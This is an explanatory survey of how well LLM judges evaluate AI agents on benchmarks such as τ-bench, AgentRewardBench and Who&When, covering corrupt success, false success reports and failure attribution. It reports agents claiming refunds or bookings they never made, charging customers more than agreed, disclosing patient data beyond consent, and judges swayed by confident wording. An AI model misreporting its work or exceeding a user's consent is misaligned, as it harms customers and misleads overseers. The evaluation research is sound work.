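The zero for the reply-only judge follows from its input, so it holds for any model. The other figures come from two small models, one simulated shop and short runs with a single planted fault in each. The planted faults also made the step-checking judge's task somewhat easier. In 75 runs the reply stated the correct refund although the agent had paid a different amount, and only a judge that could see the payment could detect the contradiction. A real agent in the same simulation always stated the amount it had paid.

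That agent, also driven by Qwen2.5 14B, made different mistakes. The rule checker found faults in 13 of its 60 runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped early, which changes the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, along with 18 of the 47 runs the checker had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. It passed seven runs in which the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. The judges were fairly close on recall minus the false-alarm rate, with 46 points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge. The sample is tiny and the checker can't detect every fault, but showing a judge the steps evidently helps less when an agent's typical mistakes show in its replies.

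A test on longer work also supports showing the judge more than the final text. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. In some runs, the system used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and the paper didn't mention it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of malpractice, such as training on test data or reporting only the best of many results. They used 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty, and planted some of the faults themselves.

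| What the judge read | Recall | False-alarm rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| The paper, the logs and the code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

When the judge saw only the paper, it did about as well as random guessing. Adding the logs and code improved its judgments on all four kinds of malpractice. The largest gain was for training on test data, where agreement rose from 46% to 80%. Even with the logs and code in its prompt, the judge missed more than a fifth of the faulty projects and flagged nearly a third of the sound ones.

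### Corrupt success on τ-bench

Checking the end state instead of the reply would catch a wrong refund but miss a skipped identity check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often agents reach the right end state improperly on τ-bench. In this widely used test, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and earn a reward mainly for leaving the database in the correct state.

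The team applied six checks to every run. Four concern the agent's integrity: whether its actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it claimed to have done, and whether the data it reported matched the tool results. The other two concern whether it respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. A rewarded run that fails any check counts as a corrupt success.

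| Agent and domain | Rewarded runs | Rewarded runs that pass all six checks | Share of rewarded runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral ranks above Kimi by reward and below it once violations count.

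Two rewarded runs ended with a correct database even though the agent gave the customer late or wrong information. In one, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but the Mistral agent charged $209 to the customer's gift card and mentioned the larger sum only afterwards. In the other, the Kimi agent booked the right flight but told the customer that a connection leaving at 11 pm would leave at 5 pm.

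GPT-5, acting as the judge, found these violations by reading the policy, the expected result and the full transcript of each run, then applying the six checks. So the study is evidence against grading by end state alone, and it shows that an LLM judge can find procedural faults when it has the transcript.

The judge's flags were mostly right. The team reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and upheld 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral. This review measures the judge's precision but not its recall, because nobody searched the remaining rewarded runs for violations it had missed. The true shares of corrupt successes could therefore be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so its low violation rate may partly reflect leniency or the same blind spots it had as an agent.

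Some upheld violations were partly the benchmark's fault. In one case, a customer confirmed a new booking and the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the GPT-5 agent had no chance to make the booking. The judge recorded this as a failure to act. Yet the agent would have lost its reward if it had made this legitimate booking, because the test required the database to stay unchanged. The agent had also committed a real violation earlier in the run, when it transferred the customer to a human against her explicit wishes.

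### Does the route matter if the result is right?

A shop owner could reasonably overlook some procedural violations if customers still get their refunds. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect reward on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation in the study was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the protocol forbids but which needn't affect the customer.

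The objection is also reasonable for software, because how an agent wrote a program doesn't change whether the program is correct. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, studied 1,136 runs in which agents fixed a real bug and passed the tests. They classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent made repeated blind attempts, undid its earlier progress, or didn't verify its work. Someone who needs only the fix and trusts the tests has little reason to reject a lucky pass. The classification depends partly on how closely a run resembles other successful runs, so it could count against an unusual but sensible approach. Sahoo and colleagues argue that the process matters more when developers use the runs to train new models, when tests are expensive, or when the agent's actions can't be undone.

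A good result can also depend on luck that won't last. Mohammadi's planted faults include 50 refunds that the agent paid in full without checking eligibility. In 25 of them, the customer was due the full price, so the amount was right. In the other 25, a restocking fee applied, so the agent overpaid. A shop that looked only at results would approve the first 25 runs and miss the skipped eligibility check that caused the overpayments in the other 25.

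The objection fails when the step itself harms someone. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from the records of real patient advocates, who help people get care from insurers and clinics. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent, Claude Opus 5, to contact his primary care office. The agent also booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and cited a consent that covered only the primary care office. The appointment was a required outcome, but booking it did not undo the disclosure.

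The 14 models in this test achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but 254 of those successful runs (28%) broke a rule on permission, evidence or prohibited actions. The share that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. A program, not an LLM judge, checked each action as it happened, so overly strict judging can't account for all corrupt success. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the violations weren't efficient shortcuts.

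Part of this dispute is about what counts as a result. Any customer would recognise the $209 charge as a harm, and τ-bench missed it because its database check didn't include the price the customer had agreed to. A better check of the final state could catch that, but it couldn't show whether the agent asked for consent before acting.

An evaluator who counts procedure must still decide how heavily to penalize each violation. Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for any failed check, and they suggest weighting violations by risk as a next step. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 300 agent tasks, reserves the harshest penalty for 125 specified actions, such as breaches of a task's safety rules. Any one of these actions reduces the whole score to zero, while a clumsy but permitted route is not penalized in itself.

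## Is it enough to show the judge the full record of the work?

Showing the judge the full record is usually not enough. A judge needs the record to detect a skipped identity check, but it must also compare the steps with the task and notice when the agent's own account is wrong. Judges built on models from 2024 and 2025 often failed at this on realistic runs. In a test from late 2026, newer judges accepted few failed runs but rejected many successful ones. In one company's system, the judge logged more than 200 suspected faults that the surrounding software never read.

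### Judging web agents

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested 12 LLM judges on 1,302 runs by web agents, which operate a browser to do things like buy a product or update a work schedule. Six experts reviewed the runs and answered three questions about each: did the agent achieve the goal, did it cause unwanted side effects, and did it get stuck repeating itself? When a second expert relabelled some of the runs, the two agreed on success in 89% of cases. (*AJ-Bench* (2026) uses the name AgentRewardBench for a different test, Agent-RewardBench by Men and colleagues.)

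The judges were given less information than the experts. Most received the goal, the agent's actions and written reasoning, and only the last page, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline that screen readers also use). The main measure was precision, the share of the runs a judge passed that had really succeeded. The table shows four of the judges and the benchmarks' official scoring programs.

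| Evaluator | Precision | Share of successful runs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, last page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, last page as screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, last page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge that reads a summary of every page change | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Official scoring programs | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. Precision also depends on how many runs succeed, so the judges didn't necessarily miss 30% of the failures. If three in ten runs succeeded, the GPT-4o judge would have rejected about 85% of the failed ones.

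Its mistakes were still large enough to distort a comparison between agents. These are the success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted shopping, map, forum and other sites:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

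The judge and the programs both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

The programs erred in the opposite direction from the judge. Across all the benchmarks, they rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the program required the exact text "Acadia National Park". A check written in code can therefore give a wrong verdict if whoever wrote it didn't foresee every valid answer.

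Lù and colleagues examined the judges' mistakes and found that judges too readily believed the agent's reasoning. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge accepted this because it had no screenshot and so lacked the evidence to spot the mistake. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent stopped before the purchase, but the judge misread the evidence it had and wrote that the agent had bought it.

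Showing the judge more of the last page made little difference to its precision. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision was 60.7% without the page, 61.5% with the text outline, 64.5% with the screenshot and 62.1% with both. The extra material made the judge worse at recognising repetition. It recognised 59% of the repetitive runs when it saw only actions and reasoning, but 17% when it also saw the outline and the screenshot.

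### Newer judges reject more

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested much newer models on 292 of these runs, 92 successful and 200 failed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Kev-4B is a small open model that returns only probabilities.

| Judge | Failed runs rejected (of 200) | Successful runs rejected (of 92) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 196 | 60 | 78% |
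| Claude Opus 5.5 | 194 | 42 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 186 | 32 | 84% |
| Kev-4B | 157 | 11 | 82% |

Opus 5.5 accepted only six of the 200 failures, but it also rejected nearly half of the successful runs. This judge would make an agent's measured success rate far too low, whereas the GPT-4o judge of 2025 mostly made it too high. Opus 5.5 ranks the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.93, so a different cut-off would help.

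Some of the rejections may be reasonable caution by judges that couldn't confirm a success from the material they had. Subramanian gave them no screenshots, even for the nearly one-third of tasks that depended on images. They also received at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step and 12,000 characters of the last page.

The judges were much worse at telling whether the agent had done the task properly. The large models' F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) were between 27% and 34% for detecting side effects, such as buying an extra product. These figures are rough because only 19 runs had side effects, but GPT-4o mini also did badly in 2025, when at least 92% of its side-effect warnings were wrong. Judges now detect repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%.

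Judges of phone agents do better when they see more of the run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods on 931 runs with human labels. With GPT-5-mini, a method that used only the last screen agreed with the labels on 76% of runs, while one that used 48 screenshots from across the run agreed on 91%. The prompts also differed, so the screenshots may not explain the whole gap. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

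The number of screenshots matters less than whether the judge can read them. At about equal cost, GPT-5-mini agreed with 91.2% of the labels when it saw 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, and with 86.6% when it saw 192 at 1/64 of it.

The remaining errors depended on the judge model. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and the judges had rejected a success in 30 of them, often because the last screen didn't show something the agent had completed earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78, and the judges had accepted a failure in 71 of them, often because they overlooked a condition in the task, such as a request for the *nearest* car park. *VeriCUA* (2026) also reports a judge that accepted 15% of the failed runs on an Android test and 28% on a desktop test.

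Which error is worse depends on what the judge is used for. Lù and colleagues emphasise precision because they have training in mind, where accepting a failed attempt teaches the agent to repeat a mistake. But in Wang and colleagues' study, a judge's precision did not correlate with how well it reproduced the human ranking of agents, while its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, had a correlation of 0.87.

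### When the agent wrongly reports success

A judge most needs to doubt the agent's words in cases of false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that reports an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the database contains no record of either. The study covers 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench by agents from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the database check.

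Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for typical phrases. Wording like "successfully" or "has been" counted as false success, and wording like "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" as honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels matched the phrase-based ones on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage or correct false claims. However, telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can do this, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

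Five judges then assessed 295 runs, which included false successes, real successes and honest failures. Each judge used five prompts. One contained the full transcript, one left out the agent's last message, one added a checklist, one included only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results, and one contained an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Advani also gave three judges the official task specification, including the list of expected actions. The table shows how well the judges separated false successes from real ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

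| Judge | Full transcript | Last message removed | Full transcript and expected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | – |

No combination exceeded 0.65. The result with the expected actions is the most damaging, because a judge could compare that list with the tool calls in the transcript. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. But the study shortened each tool result to 300 characters in the transcripts for its trained classifiers. If the judges received the same version, they were missing some of the evidence.

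Advani attributes this to judges treating confident closing words as evidence of completion. In the most direct test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style and left the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Wording therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message improved three of the five judges by 0.03 to 0.08 and left even the best at 0.64.

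The judges also gave honest failures much higher failure scores than false successes, although both had failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the difference is sensible. An agent's admission that it couldn't do the task is good evidence that it didn't.

The same problem affects the second half of the study, on AppWorld, where coding agents do tasks across simulated email, payment and music apps. Three judges read the sequence of calls the agent made, but not the results, and had to say whether the agent completed the task. The best AUROC was 0.54, but it measures how well the judges separated false successes from honest failures, and the correct answer for both is "not completed". A judge that gave every run that answer with equal confidence would score exactly 0.5, so the 0.54 isn't evidence that judges can't recognise failure.

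Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37 on AppWorld, which shows that it rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures. Advani attributes this to judges taking longer sequences of calls as a sign of success. That doesn't fit the easiest tasks, where agents that falsely reported success had made fewer calls (23 on average) than agents that admitted failure (37).

The judges were also older or weaker than several of the agents they assessed. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the newest of the five, Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so no 2026 model was tested as a judge. GPT-5 did well on a related task in Cao and colleagues' study of corrupt success.

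### Are simple classifiers better at this?

For routine monitoring, Advani recommends replacing the judge with a small classifier. It counts words and word pairs in a transcript and learns from labelled examples which ones are typical of false success. It runs in about a millisecond. On tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the best judge.

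This comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from hundreds of labelled runs, whereas the judges had no examples. The labels came from phrases in the last message, so every false success contained one of these phrases, but a real success didn't have to. A classifier could therefore score well partly by finding the phrases.

Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most useful features, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. But in that check the same tasks could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier might instead have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

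A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70, close to the best judge's score, and the judge needed no training in either domain. With 50 to 100 labelled examples per class from the new domain, the simplest version of the classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

Another of the study's results isn't a fair comparison. Advani reports that if people review the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The published precision figures, 50% and 58%, reveal how common false successes were in each test:

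share of false successes = flagged share × precision / recall

This gives the share of runs that are false successes as 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of them, and random flagging would be expected to find 10%. The judge's 13% is therefore still poor, but not five times worse than the classifier's result. The AUROC figures don't have this problem because they don't depend on how common the faults are.

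The classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but it was trained to separate false claims from admitted failures, while the judges had to decide whether the task was complete.

### Faults that the judge noted and the system ignored

*Catching One in Five* describes a company's agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The company tested it in simulated conversations, mostly with five to nine customer turns, and an LLM judge scored each one. A human analyst then reviewed the full transcripts and tool calls. In one batch, the analyst found nine recurring faults. The automated evaluation had caught two of them, or 22%, but with so few faults the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects. The release gate, which decides whether a conversation passes, had flagged none.

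The zero doesn't measure the judge's ability, because the gate never used the judge's scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or did not pass a fixed test, so even a perfect judge connected in this way would have caught none of the 23.

The rubric caused a separate problem because its three categories covered only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. Human review found 30 recurring faults across all batches, and 15 were in areas with no category, such as keeping track of the cart or waiting for the customer's confirmation. The judge could write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and it did so in 125 of 220 conversations. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge had scored 113 of those as brand-voice problems.

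One customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy. The judge recorded the problem under brand voice, where anyone looking for safety faults would probably miss it.

The researchers take the notes as evidence that the judge usually noticed the faults. This is less certain, because they didn't check the notes against the defects that people had confirmed. In a separate check, two annotators independently labelled 80 of the conversations and between them found defects in 16, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 125 of the 220 conversations, or 57%. If the 80 were typical, about 44 of the 220 had a defect that at least one annotator would find, so at least 81 of the judge's notes were about other conversations. Some of those notes may describe real defects that both annotators would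 miss, but many are probably false alarms.

The company would therefore need to do more than connect the notes to the gate, because a gate that failed every conversation that had a note would block more than half of them. Better categories would make the notes easier to sort, but someone would still have to measure how often the notes are right.

### Long and busy records

The biases that judges show on finished texts may have equivalents for trajectories, though researchers have measured few of them. KC's *BabelJudge* defines a direct test for length bias, which repeats some steps of a correct run and checks whether the judge prefers the padded version. It also defines eight other alterations, such as an invented tool call or a missing step, but reports no results for any of the nine.

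*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides the closest evidence, describing an "effort bias" in judges. When a request needed no tools, judges often marked down agents that answered directly and favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls. An agent trained with such a judge could learn to add pointless steps. When a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges also rewarded the agent for completing the original plan.

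Long records can also make a judge less accurate. In the same study, accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that compared two runs, probably because the prompt then contains both. Newer models may handle long records better. On LongRewardBench, a general test of judging long inputs, Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 with reasoning was 85% accurate on inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 80% accurate at about 32,000.

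Selecting the relevant parts of the record can help. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two judges of web agents. WebVoyager's judge receives every screenshot and the agent's final answer. WebJudge receives filtered screenshots and is designed to rely less on the agent's answer, which may be false. In the same test, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time and WebVoyager's judge 78.7%.

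### Why judges did better on short scripted runs

By contrast, in the simulated refund desk, a small model that checked each step caught every planted fault that left the reply unchanged. That judge had a written procedure to compare the steps with. The judges in *AgentRewardBench* had only the user's goal and had to work out what a successful run would look like.

Explicit criteria can matter more than the full record. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, the judge never sees the trajectory. It decides whether the agent's output meets a single criterion, given only the task, the output and a log of what the agent changed. It matched the experts' labels on 98.5% of 747 criteria. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the judge was given a reference recording of a person doing the same web task. Its verdicts matched those of task-specific programs on 90.5% to 95.9% of runs, depending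 on the agent.

Criteria don't help every judge, though. In the false-success study, the lists of expected actions barely improved the judgments of GPT-4o or Llama 3.3. The study's checklist didn't help either, but it contained general questions, such as whether the agent's actions matched the request, rather than rules that a particular step could break.

The records also differ in what they contain. On the refund desk, the judge saw the result of every tool call. Most of the web judges saw only the last page and relied on the agent's own account of the earlier ones. The AppWorld judges saw which calls the agent had made but not the results, so they couldn't tell whether a payment had gone through or returned an error.

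The kind of fault also matters. Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed seven of the 13 faulty runs by a real agent, and those seven were much like the false successes on τ²-bench. Mohammadi's judge had clear rules and a complete record of a short run, so none of the other differences can explain the misses.

The effect of a run's length on the judge is still unknown. The scripted runs had six steps, while agents in realistic tests can take dozens or hundreds. But the longer runs also had vaguer criteria, less detailed records and different faults, and none of these studies placed the same fault in both a short run and a long one.

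## Can the judge find the step at which the work went wrong?

To know what to fix after a run fails, a developer needs to know which step went wrong. Finding that step is harder than noticing the failure because one mistake can affect many later steps. In an October 2026 test, the best judges found the step that people had labelled as the mistake in about half of the short agent logs and fewer than 40% of the long ones. Judges are much better at identifying which milestones an agent reached.

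### What makes a step decisive

Suppose the shop refunds broken goods in full but deducts a 15% restocking fee from unwanted ones. The customer with the broken $80 kettle asks for a refund, and the agent does the following:

1. It verifies her identity.
2. It looks up the order, then looks it up again for no reason.
3. It opens the policy on unwanted goods.
4. It calculates a refund of $68.
5. It pays $68.
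6. It tells her that $68 is on its way.

She should have received $80. The failure shows in steps 5 and 6, but the agent made its mistake in step 3. The calculation in step 4 is correct for the policy the agent had opened. For this reason, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the visible symptom from the decisive step.

The usual definition of a decisive error comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Take a failed run, replace a mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. The error at step t is decisive if

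Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0

If several steps qualify, the label is the earliest one. In the example, the agent could have saved the run by opening the right policy in step 3, noticing in step 4 that the policy didn't fit, or refunding $80 in step 5, so the label is step 3. The repeated lookup in step 2 is also a mistake, but without it the agent would still have refunded $68.

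That last conclusion depends on how much the later steps may change. Zhang, Yin and colleagues let them change "to ensure correctness". If that means every step after the correction is right, removing the repeated lookup would also make the run succeed, because the agent would go on to open the right policy. The definition identifies a useful step only if the later steps change no more than the correction requires.

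The decisive step may also have looked reasonable at the time. Suppose the customer first says only that she wants to return the kettle, and mentions the damage after step 3. Opening the policy on unwanted goods in step 3 was sensible, and the agent's mistake was not checking the policy again in step 4. But a judge reading the log afterwards could easily choose step 3, because a different action there would have made the run succeed.

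Judges rarely carry out the correction. They read the log and estimate which correction would have worked, as *Who Broke the System?* (2026) explains. *DoVer* (2025) instead changes the suspected step and runs the agent again from there. This is a more direct test, but *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out that everything after the change runs live and may differ from the original run. The new run could succeed by luck or fail because of a new mistake, so a single rerun isn't enough to show whether the suspected step caused the failure.

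### Finding the first error in a proof

Errors are easier to locate in mathematics, because the text of a solution usually contains what a judge needs to check each step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems ranging from primary school to olympiad level. The judge must name the earliest step that contains an error, or report that there is none.

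One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to get cos 208° = cos(−28°). The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but leads to the answer 28 instead of 152. It is debatable whether such a step counts as correct, so the test asks only for the first error.

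Even experts found this difficult. The annotators had doctoral-level training and a reference solution, but the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed. In the hardest group, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the remaining faulty solutions, compared with 80% of the sound ones. The scores therefore cover only solutions on which at least three annotators agreed.

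Checking only the final answers would have missed many of the errors. In the hardest group, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step, compared with 3.5% in the easiest.

The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on faulty solutions and one on sound ones, so a judge can't do well by always reporting an error or never reporting one. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) updated the comparison in November. Its own small models, trained to assess individual steps, scored 74 to 76, and o1-mini was still first. But the comparison includes no recent leading model, so 87.9 is probably well below what judges can now achieve.

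Their study also shows why a judge should see the steps that follow the one it is checking. Models often try an idea, notice a problem and go back. A judge that has read only as far as the failed idea may report it as the first error, even though the model later corrects it. The judge chose the wrong location in 37.6% of cases when it couldn't see the later steps, and in 15.7% when it could.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared noticing an error with locating it. Mathematicians checked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. The scores use the same harmonic mean.

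| Judge | Is there an error anywhere? | Which step has the first error? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| o3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gives a judge credit for noticing an error in a faulty solution even if it flags the wrong step. In practice, a judge can correctly say that a solution fails and still send its author to the wrong line. The choice of problems also affects the scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here.

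### Who failed, and when?

An agent's log is harder to check than a proof because a step may depend on a web page or file that the log doesn't fully reproduce. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 logs for the Who&When dataset, all from failed runs in which several agents worked together on research questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

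The team then gave GPT-4o the logs in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log and named the agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it read the log one step at a time and stopped when it judged that a step contained a mistake. In the binary search, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on that half until one step was left. The table averages the results from prompts that included the correct answer to the research question and prompts that didn't. The short logs had at most 10 steps and the long ones had 5 to 130.

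| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| All at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Binary search | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |

Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent but no better than guessing for the step. On long logs, though, its answer was within five steps of the label 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step method. The team combined the two methods by naming the agent first and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on long logs to 12%, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for all three basic methods.

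These results are now mainly of historical interest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on part of the same dataset. It gives only percentages, but every one is a multiple of 1/63 for the short logs and 1/28 for the long ones, so the test sets evidently had 63 and 28 logs. The counts below are based on those sizes.

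| Judge | Right step, short logs (of 63) | Right step, long logs (of 28) | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 (52.4%) | 10 (35.7%) | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 (50.8%) | 7 (25.0%) | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 (50.8%) | 10 (35.7%) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 (46.0%) | 11 (39.3%) | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 (42.9%) | 8 (28.6%) | 68% |

The ranking is unreliable because there are so few logs. GPT-5.6 Terra beat Opus 5 by one log on the short logs, and Opus 4.8 beat it by one on the long logs. The 95% interval is about 40% to 64% for the best short-log result and 24% to 58% for the best long-log result. Both intervals are far above GPT-4o's 20% and 8%, so the improvement since 2025 is real. Opus 5 identified the responsible agent in 23 of the 28 long logs, which could be enough for a developer who wants to know which agent's instructions to rewrite.

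Tests that ask for the first error, whether or not it decided the outcome, also show that judges are better at checking steps than at locating the fault. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning classified 82% of steps correctly, but its accuracy in finding the first error was 66%. When the model ran without reasoning, its step accuracy was 2.9 points lower on a harder set of questions than on an easier one, while its first-error accuracy was 16.8 points lower.

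### Do models know more than they answer?

Zheng, Wu and colleagues suspected that small models have information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained a linear probe on the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) of each of seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The probe is a simple classifier that scores how likely each step is to be the mistake.

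On short logs, the models' answers identified the right step 11% to 24% of the time, even with the best of three prompting methods for each model. The probes identified it 37% to 48% of the time. On long logs, the answers were right 4% to 18% of the time and the probes 18% to 29%. The number of short logs on which a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right was within three of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

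The team also tried to make the models use this information. They found the parts of each model whose attention tended to fall on the faulty step and used them to influence the parts that produce the answer. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short logs from 14% to 30%.

But as with Advani's word-counting classifier, the comparison favours the probes, which had labelled examples to learn from. A probe may partly have learned what sort of step usually goes wrong in these systems, rather than picking up the model's recognition of a particular mistake. Training the probe on one type of system and testing it on another would help to distinguish these explanations. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about larger models, whose activations the team could not inspect.

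### How far do people agree on the step?

A judge can't reliably match a label that experts dispute. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently labelled failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. They then discussed the disputed cases until they agreed, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgments were.

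*CodeTracer* (2026) gives annotators a more definite procedure for coding agents. They start from the failing test, find the step that produced the error, and keep tracing back to the decision that caused it until no earlier step is faulty. Two annotators working independently agreed on the critical step with a kappa of 0.73. A failing test gives them a fixed place to start, which a wrong answer to a research question doesn't.

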